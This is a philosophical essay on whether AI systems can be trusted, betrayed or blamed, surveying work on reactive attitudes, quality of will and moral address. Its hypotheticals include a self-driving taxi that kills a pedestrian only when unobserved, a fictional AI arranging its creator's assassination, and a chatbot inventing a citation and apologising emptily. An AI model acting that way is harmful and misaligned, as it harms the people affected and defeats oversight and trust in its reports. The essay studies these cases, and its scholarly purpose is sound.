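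However, people do say that they trust their own car and distrust their neighbour's old wreck. *Trustworthy AI*, a reply to several critics, argues that anyone who ties trust to betrayal, and also denies that machines can betray us, must treat such talk as mistaken, and that this counts against the view. The objection seems weak, because "trust" can have one sense for cars and another for friends. Similarly, we say that the frost is to blame for a burst pipe, and we can deny that frost deserves reproach without calling that statement a mistake. Giubilini's explanation, that we trust cars only to the extent that we think of them as human-like, is less plausible, since most people who distrust a rickety ladder aren't imagining that it has a character.

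### Nguyen and the experienced climber

Nguyen thinks philosophers have misdescribed how climbers relate to their ropes. A nervous beginner halfway up a wall is relying on her rope completely, but she keeps worrying about it and going over the reasons why it won't break. We would naturally say she doesn't trust it yet. In one training method, she jumps off repeatedly from just above her last anchor point until falling becomes boring. Eventually she stops thinking about the rope and pays attention to the climb.

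Nguyen calls a climber's trust in her rope an *unquestioning attitude*. It combines a disposition to accept straight away that the rope will hold with a second disposition to turn aside questions about whether it will. Strong enough evidence can still override both. People can take this attitude toward the ground, a search engine or their own memory, and also toward other people. After a driver swerved across a country road and hit him head-on, Nguyen could no longer stop worrying about other drivers. He had lost his trust in them, although he relied on them as much as before and his opinion of their good will hadn't changed.

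He also thinks that when this kind of trust fails, we can feel something stronger than disappointment. He quotes an earthquake survivor who described being "betrayed by the ground underneath you", and suggests that philosophers find such language odd partly because they have led rather comfortable lives. He argues that we build things into our own agency by trusting them without question. He is annoyed if a shelf collapses, but if his car's steering or his memory fails, something that had been working almost as a part of him has stopped doing so. He calls the feeling a kind of alienation, and says that it belongs to an *integrative stance*, which we take towards our own parts and towards things we are trying to make into parts of a larger whole.

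This is a convincing account of an experience that "mere reliance" describes badly. It also explains why people can be more upset when a phone fails than when a shelf does. The feeling is not always just anger at a manufacturer. A climber wondering about an old rope wants to know what has happened to *this* rope since she bought it, and the maker's intentions are irrelevant to that.

On Nguyen's account, a climbing rope can betray someone without being a fit target of blame. He says explicitly that he isn't trying to show that simple objects are open to moral criticism. Similarly, you can reproach your memory for losing a name without expecting it to explain itself. Nguyen also allows that people can deserve blame without having betrayed anyone. If the payroll staff at his university neglect their commitments, he may be furious with them, but he wouldn't feel betrayed, because they aren't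 close enough to him.

Nguyen's account may also fit a calendar better than it fits more independent AI systems. He suggests that farmers don't feel betrayed by the weather, or gardeners by their flowers, because these things are so clearly independent that nobody tries to make them part of their own agency. A search engine can come to seem like an extension of your own attention. An AI agent that chooses its own steps towards a goal may be harder to integrate in this way, unless its user comes to see it as something like a teammate. Nguyen does allow the integrative stance towards teammates, but they are people we can blame for ordinary reasons.

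### Viehoff and the choice of a concept

In *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, Viehoff (2023) asks which concept of trust it would be best to have, rather than which one we already have, an approach philosophers call conceptual engineering. Viehoff compares a concept that restricts trust to beings with advanced capacities for agency, as Baier and Holton do, with one that extends it to objects, as Nguyen does. The comparison covers how well each concept separates trust from reliance, explains cooperation, accounts for our feelings when trust fails, and makes sense of distrust. Viehoff thinks neither concept would be clearly better if everybody understood which one they were using.

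The result depends on a weaker notion of betrayal. When a student misses an online office hour, Viehoff is slightly annoyed, but "betrayed" would be far too strong a word. So perhaps all failures of trust have only an element of surprise in common, the sudden reversal of a reasonable expectation. A violinist whose bow fails during a concert experiences this surprise too.

But passengers are also surprised when a bus that has been punctual for ten years doesn't come, and they feel ordinary disappointment. The student's case is different because the student owes Viehoff an explanation, so the annoyance is a reactive attitude even though it is mild. Without the thought that someone owed us something, we are left with a feeling that we can have about a bow or a bus, and that has little to do with blame.

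Viehoff's more original argument is that if we say AI systems are the wrong kind of thing to trust, we also lose the ability to distrust them, and can only decline to rely on them. This is a reply to critics such as Ryan, who worry that calling AI trustworthy will make people gullible. Large companies design much of this technology, and people often have little choice about using it, so Viehoff thinks it may help to have language that allows for "emotional distance, anger, and resentment".

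Viehoff claims only that such feelings may be useful, not that they are fitting, so the argument doesn't weaken the case against resenting tools. Viehoff may also exaggerate what we would lose without them. A climber who has only a doubtful rope can rely on it while checking every metre, without resenting it. Viehoff describes distrust of objects in much the same way, as a disposition to keep monitoring them.

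Other ways of widening the concept of trust also don't involve blaming the tool. Philip Nickel, whose view Viehoff finds attractive, says that we trust a medical AI system when we give it discretion over something valuable and expect it to serve its purpose. If it fails, he blames its designers. Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp, whose theory *Beyond the algorithm* describes, define trustworthiness as a disposition to meet one's obligations. They derive an AI system's obligations from the functions that its designers gave it or that its record of success has established. Their theory makes clear how a diagnostic system *ought* to detect tumours, but only in the sense that a word processor ought to save your essay.

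Viehoff also applies Holton's example of the shop owners to technology. If the public openly distrusts a product, its designers may learn that people expect more of it than bare reliability, and improve it. This could well work, but only because the designers notice the distrust and respond to it. In Holton's example, the employee himself can notice the shop owner's trust and respond. For distrust to affect an AI system in the same way, the system would have to understand that someone had expected better of it, and care.

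## Whether an AI system can show ill will or disregard

Nothing matters to a geyser or a word processor, so neither can show disregard for the people it harms. But suppose a delivery robot knocks a child over because stopping would have made it late. The robot seems to have put its schedule ahead of the child. Whether it really did depends on what it takes to care about something, and philosophers disagree about that.

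### What a word processor lacks

List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, compares AI systems with corporations because both pursue goals and affect the social world without being human. He defines an agent minimally, as something that has representations of how things are and motivations towards how things should be, and acts on the two together.

A word processor has representations of a sort, but if the disk is full, it shows an error message and stops. It has no goal of keeping your essay safe that could lead it to look for another disk. A self-driving taxi headed for the airport takes another route if a street is closed, and one that learns from experience may settle on routes its makers never thought of. The taxi's goal of reaching its destination explains why it acts differently in different circumstances.

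A cat stalking a bird also meets List's conditions. It sees where the bird is, wants to catch it and creeps up on it. A toddler who stamps on your foot meets them too. But hardly anybody thinks the cat has wronged the bird, and the toddler is exempt from blame. So minimal agency isn't enough to make something a fit target of blame, and anyone who thinks some AI systems are fit targets needs to find a relevant difference between them and cats.

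### A ruthless taxi

Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, argue that some AI systems, existing or expected soon, can show a lack of good will. They begin with Travis, a taxi driver who cares only about profit. He has learned that he usually earns more by obeying traffic rules, but can sometimes earn more by breaking them when nobody is watching. One night, while his passengers are deep in conversation, he sees a man lying in the long, narrow lane ahead. He can't drive round the man, and stopping or turning back would take time. He runs the man over because nobody would ever know.

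Tesber is a self-driving taxi that has the same goal as Travis and learned the same lesson about traffic rules. It registers that its passengers aren't paying attention and that nobody else is around. It detects the man, infers that running him over is the most efficient option, and does so. If Travis is blameworthy because he is indifferent to moral considerations, it is hard to see why Tesber isn't blameworthy too.

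The obvious answer is that "indifferent" is only a metaphor when we apply it to a car. Altehenger and colleagues try to rule this out with an argument about desire:

1. An agent is blameworthy for its conduct, in the attributability sense, if the conduct happened because the agent lacked an intrinsic desire for something morally right or good.
2. Some AI systems, including Tesber, can have intrinsic desires.
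3. Tesber has no intrinsic desire to avoid killing people.
4. Tesber ran the man over because it lacked this desire.
5. So Tesber is blameworthy, in the attributability sense, for running him over.

Premise 1 comes from Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder's 2014 book *In Praise of Desire*. On their account, you care about something if you desire it intrinsically, or for its own sake. You show ill will if you act on an intrinsic desire for something bad. You show a lack of good will if you act as you do because you have no desire for something good, even something as limited as telling the truth or relieving somebody's suffering. Altehenger and colleagues admit that this account is controversial. Other philosophers think that caring about something involves being disposed to feel certain emotions, or making judgements about what is worth doing. Altehenger and colleagues leave those views aside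 because they don't want to claim that AI systems have emotions or make such judgements. Much of their case therefore depends on choosing the theory of caring that is easiest for a machine to satisfy.

To support premise 2, Altehenger and colleagues consider the main theories of desire. The simplest functionalist theory identifies a desire for something with a disposition to do whatever you believe will bring it about. Tesber is disposed to do whatever it represents as an efficient way of making money, and it doesn't pursue money for the sake of anything further. Someone might object that these representations aren't real beliefs, because they play no part in producing speech. Altehenger and colleagues reply that this test would also deny desires to infants, most animals and people with severe aphasia. A related theory defines a desire by its function rather than by what it tends to do. An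 animal's states usually get their functions from evolution or learning, but most supporters of the theory accept that a designer can supply them too.

According to Arpaly and Schroeder's reward theory, to want something is to have a learning system that treats it as a reward. Suppose Louis is dancing with Ella. She moves her left foot forward, he moves his right foot back, and she smiles. His brain treats the smile as a reward and strengthens the link between seeing her movement and making his own, so he is more likely to do the same thing next time. On this theory, Louis therefore wants people to smile at him. Many AI systems learn by reinforcement in a similar way. If the news that a trip made money strengthens whatever processes in Tesber led to the trip, then Tesber wants money in the same sense that Louis wants smiles.

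The remaining theory identifies desires with dispositions to feel pleasure or displeasure, and it gives much less support to the claim that Tesber has desires. Altehenger and colleagues point out that nobody knows which physical or functional properties feelings depend on, so we can't rule out that an AI system has those properties. That is true, but it gives us no reason to think that Tesber has them.

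Premise 3 follows from the description of the case, in which Tesber wants only profit when it is on the road. Premise 4 needs more care, because an absence doesn't explain everything that a presence would have prevented. If aliens had brought eternal life to every creature on Earth, this year's crops would not have failed, but the lack of alien intervention doesn't explain the failure. A lack of rain may well explain it, since it could easily have rained. Likewise, the missing desire explains what Tesber did only if Tesber could easily have had that desire and would then have stopped. Altehenger and colleagues think Tesber could easily have had it, because its programmers might have put it in or Tesber might have acquired it by learning in a different environment.

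By the same reasoning, a healthcare robot that acts on an intrinsic desire to relieve suffering shows good will, and a combat drone whose only desire is to kill people, whoever they are, shows ill will.

### Toddlers and thermostats

Toddlers and dogs also seem to have intrinsic desires and to lack some morally important ones, so the account may appear to imply that they are blameworthy too. Altehenger and colleagues reply that biology prevents toddlers and dogs from having sophisticated desires, such as the desire to avoid killing people. Lacking such a desire therefore doesn't explain what they do, just as the absence of the aliens doesn't explain the harvest. If this reply fails, they think it would not be so bad to find toddlers blameworthy in a sense that doesn't justify punishing them.

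The biological reply has the odd consequence that Tesber would be blameless if its engineers had built it so rigidly that nobody could have given it a concern for human life without starting again. It would have run over the same man for the same money, but it could not easily have had the missing desire. A person born unable to care about others would also escape blame, yet Altehenger and colleagues cite several philosophers who think psychopaths are blameworthy in the attributability sense. How easily an engineer could have changed Tesber seems more relevant to whether the engineer was negligent than to whether Tesber is ruthless.

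So they may do better to accept that a toddler can be blameworthy in this thin sense, since parents sometimes rightly call a two-year-old greedy.

An ordinary thermostat lacks desires on either theory and has no quality of will. The account may also seem to include it, because it registers the temperature, has a setting, and switches on the boiler when the two don't match. But it can do only one thing. If the boiler breaks, it keeps sending the same signal, so it isn't disposed to do *whatever* would warm the room. It doesn't learn from rewards either. The same is true of a word processor's autosave.

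Suppose a manufacturer sells a thermostat that learns which settings reduce the heating bill. On the reward theory, it has an intrinsic desire for low bills. One freezing night it turns the heating off while an elderly man is asleep, and he becomes seriously ill. The thermostat has no desire to protect him, though if it has a sensor that detects whether anyone is at home, a programmer could perhaps have easily given it one. Altehenger and colleagues would then seem committed to calling the thermostat ruthless.

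They could accept this too, but most people would take it as a sign that something is missing. The missing element may be an understanding of what the agent is ignoring. Travis knows that the man in the road will die and that this matters to the man, but he drives on. Tesber "detects a man", but this might mean only that it has a label for obstacles of a certain shape. A driver who honestly mistook the man for a heap of blankets would have an excuse, and Tesber's understanding may be closer to that driver's than to Travis's. Premise 1 doesn't require an agent to understand the good that it has no desire for. If we add this requirement, the thermostat no longer qualifies, and we would have to know far more about Tesber to decide whether it does.

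### Disapproval without resentment

Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't show that Tesber is a fit target of resentment. Altehenger and colleagues defend a kind of blame that consists of a negative moral judgement of the agent and disapproval of what it did. They say that this blame need not involve anger, resentment or indignation, and that it doesn't imply that the system deserves any adverse treatment. Partly for this reason, they think their conclusion is less strange than it first sounds. To anyone who still finds it absurd, they answer that the absurdity would count against either a respected theory of blame or some very influential theories of desire, which would be worth knowing.

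As Altehenger and colleagues report, Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson-King argued in 2023 that some decision-making algorithms show too little concern for certain groups of people, and that resentment and indignation can be appropriate responses. But Babic and Johnson-King base this view on the idea that an algorithm can tend to treat some things as significant, and they don't think Arpaly and Schroeder's theory applies to the algorithms they discuss.

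Attributability blame may be useful even when its target is a machine. But you would probably feel more than disapproval toward someone who deliberately killed your brother, and nothing in the case of Tesber shows that such a response to a machine would be fitting.

### Tollon's defence of the objective attitude

Tollon (2022) argues in *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes* that existing AI systems are exempt from responsibility in every sense, including attributability. In the kind of disdain tied to attributability, we trace what someone did to a fault in their character. This differs from having a low opinion of a thing's qualities, just as admiring a person differs from admiring Table Mountain. Character consists of an agent's cares and commitments. If your usually considerate partner snaps at you after weeks of stress at work, disdain would be out of place because the outburst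 doesn't express what they stand for. Tollon thinks an AI system never stands for anything, because it cares about nothing and any values it seems to have are due to the people who designed and deployed it.

Tollon also holds that an AI system is not answerable, because it makes no judgements whose quality we could assess, although it may provide technical explanations of its outputs.

Accountability is associated with anger at an agent, which Tollon says makes us want to retaliate. It would be absurd to retaliate against a phone for crashing, however annoying the crash was. Anger at an agent also involves a complaint that the agent gave too little weight to our interests. Tollon says existing AI systems can't weigh anyone's interests or take up the perspective of those they harm, so the complaint doesn't apply to them.

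Tollon disagrees with Altehenger and colleagues about the same taxi because they mean different things by "care". Tollon follows David Shoemaker, who identifies caring with a disposition to have certain emotions. On that view, Tesber cares about nothing, not even profit. On Arpaly and Schroeder's desire-based view, it does care about profit. Tollon doesn't argue against the desire-based view, and Altehenger and colleagues don't claim to have fully defended it.

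The claim about interests is also harder to defend for a car than for the phone. Engineers could program a car to balance its passengers' comfort against the safety of people on the pavement whenever it brakes, and in one sense such a car weighs interests. Tollon might reply that the car merely applies weights its engineers chose, but that objection is about where the weights came from, not whether the car can weigh interests.

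Oimann and Tollon (2024) suggest in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* that philosophers who argue about responsibility for AI often talk past each other because they disagree about whether *being* responsible or *holding* responsible comes first. That may be right about the wider debate, but it doesn't explain the disagreement over Tesber, because both sides think a system must have something, whether desires or cares, before blaming it is fitting.

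### Does the target of blame need emotions?

In Dan Brown's novel *Origin*, an AI assistant called Winston arranges the public assassination of the billionaire who built it, because it has worked out that this is the most efficient way to publicise his announcement. Smith and Vickers (2021), in *Statistically responsible artificial intelligences*, use Winston as an example of a brilliant system that still isn't a fit target of blame, because it lacks empathy and can't understand the moral side of what it has done.

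Smith and Vickers think that an AI system is morally responsible only if people are disposed to respond to it with reactive attitudes and it has the capacities that make those attitudes appropriate. The core capacities they list are having reactive attitudes oneself, seeing other people's reactive attitudes as demands for a certain kind of regard, and responding to them. Since reactive attitudes are partly made of emotions, a being without emotions can't have them.

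They then divide AI into "strong" AI, which behaves just like an ordinary human agent and has an inner life, and "weak" AI, which imitates human behaviour and has no will. They conclude that only strong AI can be responsible, and only if it has the right emotions. Resenting weak AI would be like resenting a coffee table after banging your knee on it, however convincingly the system responded to your anger. But since they *define* weak AI as having no will, it follows trivially that weak AI can't show ill will. Tesber is hard to place under these definitions, because it has something like desires but doesn't behave much like a person and probably feels nothing.

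Smith and Vickers borrow from Hieronymi the idea that we require of one another the capacities that are statistically ordinary in our community. They consider the objection that weak AI might become so common that its capacities became the ordinary ones. They reply that if 55 per cent of the world's population were three or younger, we still wouldn't blame a three-year-old for murder. This seems right, but it suggests that the core capacities matter in themselves and that how common they are matters little.

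Resenting someone clearly requires emotions, but it is less clear why the person being resented must have them too. A man might take a drug that stops him from feeling anger, guilt, sympathy or gratitude. He knows that you need your inhaler and what it is like to be unable to breathe, and he hides it because he is curious to see what you will do. You would surely still be right to resent him. Smith and Vickers could answer that he understands from memory what he is doing to you. They may be right, but then the emotions matter because of what they taught him, and it remains open whether a system that had never had any could have learned the same thing in another way.

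Psychopaths are the nearest human comparison, and opinions about them are divided. Smith and Vickers exempt them because they lack empathy. Tollon, following Shoemaker, exempts them from accountability but allows that their acts can reveal bad character. Wilby (2023), in *Sinful AI*, observes that a child's inability to consider others makes us go easier on the child, while a sociopath's inability to sympathise tends to make us angrier. He suggests that the worse the act, the less sympathy a person needs to be blameworthy for it. A person without much sympathy may have an excuse for failing to help somebody who is very vulnerable, since that takes a good deal of it, but seeing that you shouldn't torture people takes hardly any.

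Wilby applies this to AI systems that can deliberate well but have only a weak capacity for empathy. Such systems might be excused for a tactless remark and still be fully responsible for a massacre. As it stands, his view doesn't extend to Tesber, because even the lowest standard requires *some* capacity for regard. Wilby thinks a machine that can't respond to other people's attitudes at all is just something to manage and repair.

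### Moral zombies

Some philosophers think AI systems are not fit targets of blame because they lack consciousness, meaning that there is nothing it is like to be them, as there is for a person or a bat. Himma (2009), in *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, says that it seems irrational to praise or censure anything that isn't conscious, however sophisticated its computations. He reasons that praise and punishment are rational responses only to beings that can experience states such as pride and shame.

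In *Moral zombies* (2021), Carissa Véliz argues that algorithms are not moral agents. Her title alludes to the philosophical zombie, an imaginary creature that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences. As Altehenger and colleagues summarise her view, an algorithm lacks sentience, the ability to feel pleasure and pain, and therefore also lacks agency, desires and a quality of will. They reject each of these inferences, although they don't discuss her arguments in detail.

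At least some kinds of disregard plausibly require knowing what it is like to be hurt. Someone who treads on your foot on purpose knows what a sore foot feels like and decides that yours doesn't count. A creature that had never felt anything could know that people avoid having their feet trodden on, and could predict what you would shout, but it might not understand why you minded.

In *Robots and reactive attitudes*, Antill (2024) argues that functionally sophisticated AI systems could be appropriate objects of reactive attitudes even if they weren't conscious. Antill uses love as the example and aims to show that we might owe such systems moral concern. Even if Antill is right, it doesn't follow that we could fittingly resent them. We can love a baby, and certainly owe it concern, long before it can do anything that calls for resentment.

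According to a summary by the research group MINT, Jen Semler's *Moral Agency Without Consciousness* argues that moral agency requires the ability to act, possession of moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding, and that a being could have all four without consciousness. Himma would presumably dispute most strongly that moral understanding is possible without consciousness. *How a non-conscious robot could be an agent* (Søvik 2022) describes a similar division between "standardists", who require particular internal states such as rationality, free will or consciousness, and "functionalists", who judge agency by behaviour and reactions.

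The fact that we blame people for things they did without conscious thought doesn't settle the issue. If your friend forgets to collect you from hospital, you may resent it precisely because it never crossed his mind. But he is a conscious being who had a lapse, so his case is little evidence about a being that has never been conscious. List's comparison of AI systems with corporations has a similar weakness. We blame oil companies, which have no experiences of their own, but they are full of people who do. Bernáth (2021), in *Can Autonomous Agents Without Phenomenal Consciousness Be Morally Responsible?*, finds that most defenders of the view that unconscious agents can be responsible rely on much the same argument, and that it isn't sufficient as it stands.

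List treats conscious AI as very hypothetical. He also connects consciousness to the separate question of whether artificial systems might deserve a stronger moral status. A being such as a mouse could matter morally because it can suffer, yet still not be blameworthy.

Consciousness seems to matter more for resentment than for disapproval. If we call Tesber ruthless, we are describing how it ranks profit and human life, which could be accurate even if Tesber feels nothing. If we resent it, we also take it to have slighted somebody, and it is much harder to believe that something without a point of view could do that.

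### Goals that came from somebody else

Tesber pursues profit because a company wanted profit. Hakli and Mäkelä argued in 2019 that no robot can be responsible for what it does, because its goals come from others in this way. In their view, robots resemble people manipulated into having bad desires, since engineers design robots' goals and the robots can't get rid of them. Tollon's remark that an AI system's values are due to its designers is a similar objection.

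Altehenger and colleagues reply that the origin of a character doesn't change what the character is. Even if Travis became ruthless through a bad upbringing, or because evil neuroscientists tampered with his brain, running the man over is still ruthless. They add that people also start life with desires they didn't choose and acquire others as they grow up, much as a learning system acquires new goals from experience.

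This reply is good for attributability but weaker for accountability, where fairness matters more, and the comparison with growing up has its limits. Suppose that parents raise their daughter to care only about the family firm, and as an adult she runs a man over to save the firm some money. We would blame the parents, but we would also resent her, partly because by then she could have asked herself whether the firm was worth a man's life. Tesber can revise its views about how to make money but, as Altehenger and colleagues describe it, has no way of asking whether money is worth making.

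Wilby thinks we might hold a self-driving car answerable for choosing to swerve onto the pavement when it could have braked, if it works out its own means to ends that somebody else gave it. But the choice wouldn't come from the car's "deep self", the cares and commitments that make conduct attributable to an agent. Altehenger and colleagues conclude almost the reverse. Wilby's condition for attributability seems too demanding if it requires ends that nobody else gave the agent, since Travis might fail it as well.

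The objection also exaggerates how closely a system's goals match its makers'. Tesber's makers wanted it to earn money, but they may have been horrified to find that it had learned to check for witnesses. In that case its conduct doesn't express *their* attitude towards the man in the road, although they may have been careless. If they had told it to run people over whenever that was quicker, the ill will would be theirs. Smith and Vickers similarly distinguish weak AI that merely extends its programmers' will from "black box" systems whose behaviour nobody could have predicted. They think nobody is responsible for what a black box does, provided its makers weren't negligent.

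### Language models and the characters they produce

Tesber's goal is easy to state because its inventors wrote it into the story, but nobody writes a goal like profit into a large language model, the kind of system behind most chatbots. Developers first train the model to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of human writing. They then adjust it, often by rewarding the answers that people or automated graders prefer. If a person sincerely said "I don't care what happens to you", that would be good evidence of disregard. A chatbot might produce the same words because the human writing it was trained on is full of people who say such things.

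The theories of desire that Altehenger and colleagues consider give different results here. On the reward theory, a desire is a state of a learning system that treats something as a reward. Tesber learns on the job, so it qualifies. Developers commonly reward a language model during training but stop updating it before release, so it may have no reward system at work during a conversation, and therefore no intrinsic desires on this theory. This result is awkward for the theory, because it would be strange for a system that had been pursuing a goal to lose all its desires when engineers stopped updating it. Still, the argument about Tesber doesn't automatically apply to a chatbot.

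On the simple functionalist theory, the relevant evidence is what the model is disposed to do. An experimenter could offer a model many pairs of outcomes and ask which it prefers, then swap the order of the options, reword them, or translate them into another language. If the answers change when the options swap places, the model was responding to their position. If the answers form a consistent ranking, the experimenter could then test whether the model acts on that ranking in tasks that don't mention preferences, and whether it gives anything up to do so. On Arpaly and Schroeder's account, an agent is blameworthy only for conduct explained by its desires or lack of them, and a preference that appears only in answers to questionnaires doesn't explain any conduct.

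A consistent ranking could still belong to a character the model is playing. If a user asks a model to write as a cruel landlord, the contempt in the text is the landlord's. A novelist who wrote the same text would not be insulting tenants. The polite assistant that most users meet may also be a character that developers trained the model to produce by default.

However, an actor who plays a poisoner doesn't poison anybody, while a model that produces a ruthless assistant can send real emails if it has access to an email account. If a goal-like state leads the model to look for ways round an obstacle and choose among them, that state is a desire on the functionalist theory, even if we also call it part of a performance. The better reason to hesitate is that the next user may call up a character with the opposite goals. Travis will still be ruthless with his next fare, which is part of why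 the ruthlessness is his. Tollon's stressed partner is a useful comparison. A vicious message reveals little about what a model is generally like if it appears only after an elaborate and unusual prompt, but it would reveal more if it kept appearing in ordinary conversations.

Claims about emotions need similar care. Suppose researchers find a pattern of activity inside a model that appears when a text involves anger, and that strengthening this pattern makes the model's replies more hostile. This would be better evidence of anger than the model's statement that it is angry, because the pattern would affect the model's behaviour in some of the ways anger affects ours. But a model needs a way to track anger just to write a convincing quarrel between two characters, so researchers would also have to show that the pattern responds to how people treat the model itself, rather than to whoever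 is angry in the text. Even then, Himma and Véliz could say that nothing in the model *feels* angry.

Smith and Vickers suggest that we borrow a rule from octopus researchers and ascribe human-like capacities to an AI system only when nothing else can explain its behaviour. The rule suits octopuses because they don't learn from human writing. Almost anything that a language model writes about its feelings and wishes could be an imitation of what people have written about theirs, so a strict version of the rule would exclude language models more or less permanently. A less strict version would give most weight to conduct that we wouldn't expect from imitation. For example, a model might keep protecting somebody's interests, even when this made it do its task less well, in a situation where the people in its training texts would typically have looked after themselves.

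## Whether an AI system can understand and answer blame

A historian asks a chatbot for a source on wheat prices in the 1840s. It cites an article in a real journal, with an author, volume and page numbers, and she spends an afternoon looking for it before realising it doesn't exist. She sends the chatbot an angry message. It apologises, admits that it made up the reference and promises to be more careful.

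Geysers and toddlers can't understand and answer blame. According to the argument from address, geysers aren't fit targets of blame because they can't grasp a demand, but a chatbot seems to grasp one very well. So even someone who doubts that a chatbot can show ill will might think it is the right sort of thing to reproach.

### Watson on moral address

Holton observes in the lecture notes *Free Will XI* that Strawson's account easily explains why excuses work. Exemptions, such as the toddler's, are harder to explain. Gary Watson's essay *Responsibility and the Limits of Evil* explains them by treating resentment as a form of moral address.

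Macnamara, in *Blame, Communication, and Morally Responsible Agency*, reconstructs the argument that Watson and others build on this idea. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A morally responsible agent is someone who is eligible to be blamed.
2. Blame, in the form of resentment or indignation, is a message addressed to the wrongdoer.
3. Only someone who can give a message the response it seeks is eligible to be its addressee.
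4. Blame seeks a sincere acknowledgement of fault, which typically means feeling guilty and expressing the guilt by apologising and making amends.
5. So a morally responsible agent must be capable of that response, and this takes an ability to appreciate moral considerations.

Macnamara illustrates premise 2 with a demand that her children clean their rooms. If their grandmother overhears and cleans the rooms herself, Macnamara hasn't got the response she sought from her children. Likewise, if the chatbot's makers read the historian's message and fix the problem, that may be just what she needs, but it isn't the chatbot's response to her rebuke.

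Macnamara answers T. M. Scanlon's version of the worry about silent blame by saying that a message can exist before anyone sends it, like a "No Trespassing" sign still in its owner's garage. Premise 4 matters more for AI, because if blame seeks guilt, a chatbot that feels nothing can't respond to it properly, however much it understands. Macnamara acknowledges that someone could argue that blame seeks a different response, one that requires no moral competence, but says that nobody in the literature had yet done so.

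Watson saw that his own view could excuse extreme evil, since a person who is evil enough may be deaf to moral demands. One way to avoid this is to distinguish understanding a demand from accepting it. Victims can still address a torturer who knows exactly what they are demanding and laughs at them. Similarly, we can't tell whether an AI system can understand a rebuke just from whether it ignores the rebuke or apologizes.

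### McKenna's conversation

McKenna (2012), in *Conversation and Responsibility*, compares holding people responsible to a conversation. An action's meaning depends on the quality of the agent's will, much as an utterance's meaning depends on the speaker. If a driver soaks you because he couldn't be bothered to slow down, his action conveys that you don't count. When you resent him, you are replying to that. He can then apologise, offer an excuse or dispute the charge, and you can accept his account or press him further. As Botting explains in *A dialectical model of moral address*, McKenna calls this process a "moral responsibility exchange".

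The historian's exchange has the same structure, but its first step is doubtful. A research assistant who invented a reference to avoid admitting that he had found nothing would show that he put his own comfort ahead of the historian's work. A language model produces an invented reference in much the same way as a real one, by generating text that fits what came before. If there was no attitude behind the invention, the historian is replying to something that was never said to her, in McKenna's sense, and the chatbot, in apologizing, disowns an attitude it never had.

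McKenna's comparison can also make chatbots look like better candidates for blame than they are. He uses conversation as an analogy. The driver's action has meaning even though he says nothing, and a man who apologises clumsily may still complete the exchange. Chatbots are very good at literal conversation, but that skill is only one of the things the analogy covers.

### More than a suitable reply

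*The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow and Flenady, 2025) uses two examples from the philosopher Robert Brandom. A trained parrot squawks "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. It may be as reliable as a person, but it doesn't know that red things are coloured, or that they aren't green. A two-year-old walks into the room and says that the house is on fire, but doesn't pick up a favourite toy and run. Neither the parrot nor the child means what the words mean, because neither grasps what follows from them.

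We can ask the same about a rebuke. If the chatbot has understood that it invented a reference, it should see that the other six references it supplied that morning are now suspect, as is the paragraph it based on the missing article. It should check these without waiting for another complaint. It should also tell a deserved rebuke from an undeserved one. If the historian discovers that she had misspelled the author's name and then finds the article, a chatbot that understood the original charge would see that it had nothing to apologise for.

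By this measure, some chatbots have done badly. In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) report that in October 2024 they opened a conversation with Microsoft's Copilot by complaining that a wrong answer "the other day" had cost them $130. Copilot replied that it was really sorry, that it understood how frustrating this was, and that their trust was important to it. Nothing in the conversation showed what the answer had been, or whether there had been one. A person who apologised like that would be trying to smooth things over, and we would learn to discount their apologies.

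This is a failing of particular systems, and developers can correct it with training. Sparrow and Flenady think something more basic is missing, because understanding involves action as well as inference. They say ChatGPT can report that a red thing is coloured but cannot stop when a light turns red. The example is dated, since self-driving cars stop at red lights and language models now operate other software. An AI system that withdrew its bad references from a shared document and wrote to everyone who had downloaded the document would be acting on its apology.

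But even all this might not amount to understanding a *demand*. Suppose the chatbot gets an automatic notice from a library catalogue that no such article exists. It now has the same reason to check its other references as it had after the historian's message. As Macnamara notes, Watson and Stephen Darwall think that an addressee of blame must also recognise the authority of the person making the demand. The historian, unlike the catalogue, is entitled to an acknowledgement, because the lost afternoon was hers. If the chatbot words its reply to her as an apology and its reply to the catalogue as a correction, it shows a grasp of the etiquette. It is much harder to show that her entitlement itself matters to the chatbot, and some people would fail that test too.

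### What the rebuke changes

The rebuke has an effect within the conversation. A language model generates each reply from the text so far, which now includes the historian's complaint and the chatbot's apology. The chatbot may then become more cautious, or warn her that it can't confirm a page number. If she asks for another source, she may well get a better one than if she hadn't complained.

Her anger usually doesn't change the stored model, the very large set of numbers fixed by training. At the same moment, the model may be inventing a reference for someone else. The developer might later use her conversation, along with many others, to train a new version. But that would be the developer's decision, and it would be a stretch to say that the chatbot had kept its promise to her.

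Whether a chatbot carries anything into later conversations depends on the product. As Magnus and colleagues explain, many chatbots keep nothing once a user closes the window. Others can draw on earlier exchanges, though the user may have switched this feature off or may not know whether it is on. Suppose the historian's chatbot stores a note that she wants it to verify references, and adds the note to the text of her next conversation. The promise then has some effect on her later conversations, but none on anyone else's. If she deletes the note, the effect disappears.

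Magnus and colleagues think moral agency requires making plans and keeping up long-term relationships, so they treat chatbots' poor memory as a reason to deny that chatbots can be moral agents. But a man with severe amnesia who spills your coffee may be mortified and apologise sincerely, even though he will have forgotten it in ten minutes. His promise to be careful tomorrow is unreliable, but his apology is real. Poor memory is therefore a strong reason to doubt a chatbot's promise but a much weaker reason to doubt its apology, so if the apology is empty, there must be some other reason.

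### Which thing did it?

When the historian writes "*you* made that up", she could be addressing the trained model, the copy of it running her conversation, or the character it presents to her.

The trained model is the most plausible source of the fault, since it tended to invent references before the user's conversation began and will still do so after it ends. But her rebuke doesn't change the model, and the same model can play a helpful librarian for her and a pirate for the next user. Blaming it would be like blaming someone's upbringing for an insult, which may correctly explain the cause but isn't addressed to anyone.

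The running copy does receive the rebuke, but it is an odd thing to resent because it will be gone when she closes the window. It might not be one continuous process either. A provider can send her first message to one machine and her second to another, so that only the text of the conversation connects the two machines.

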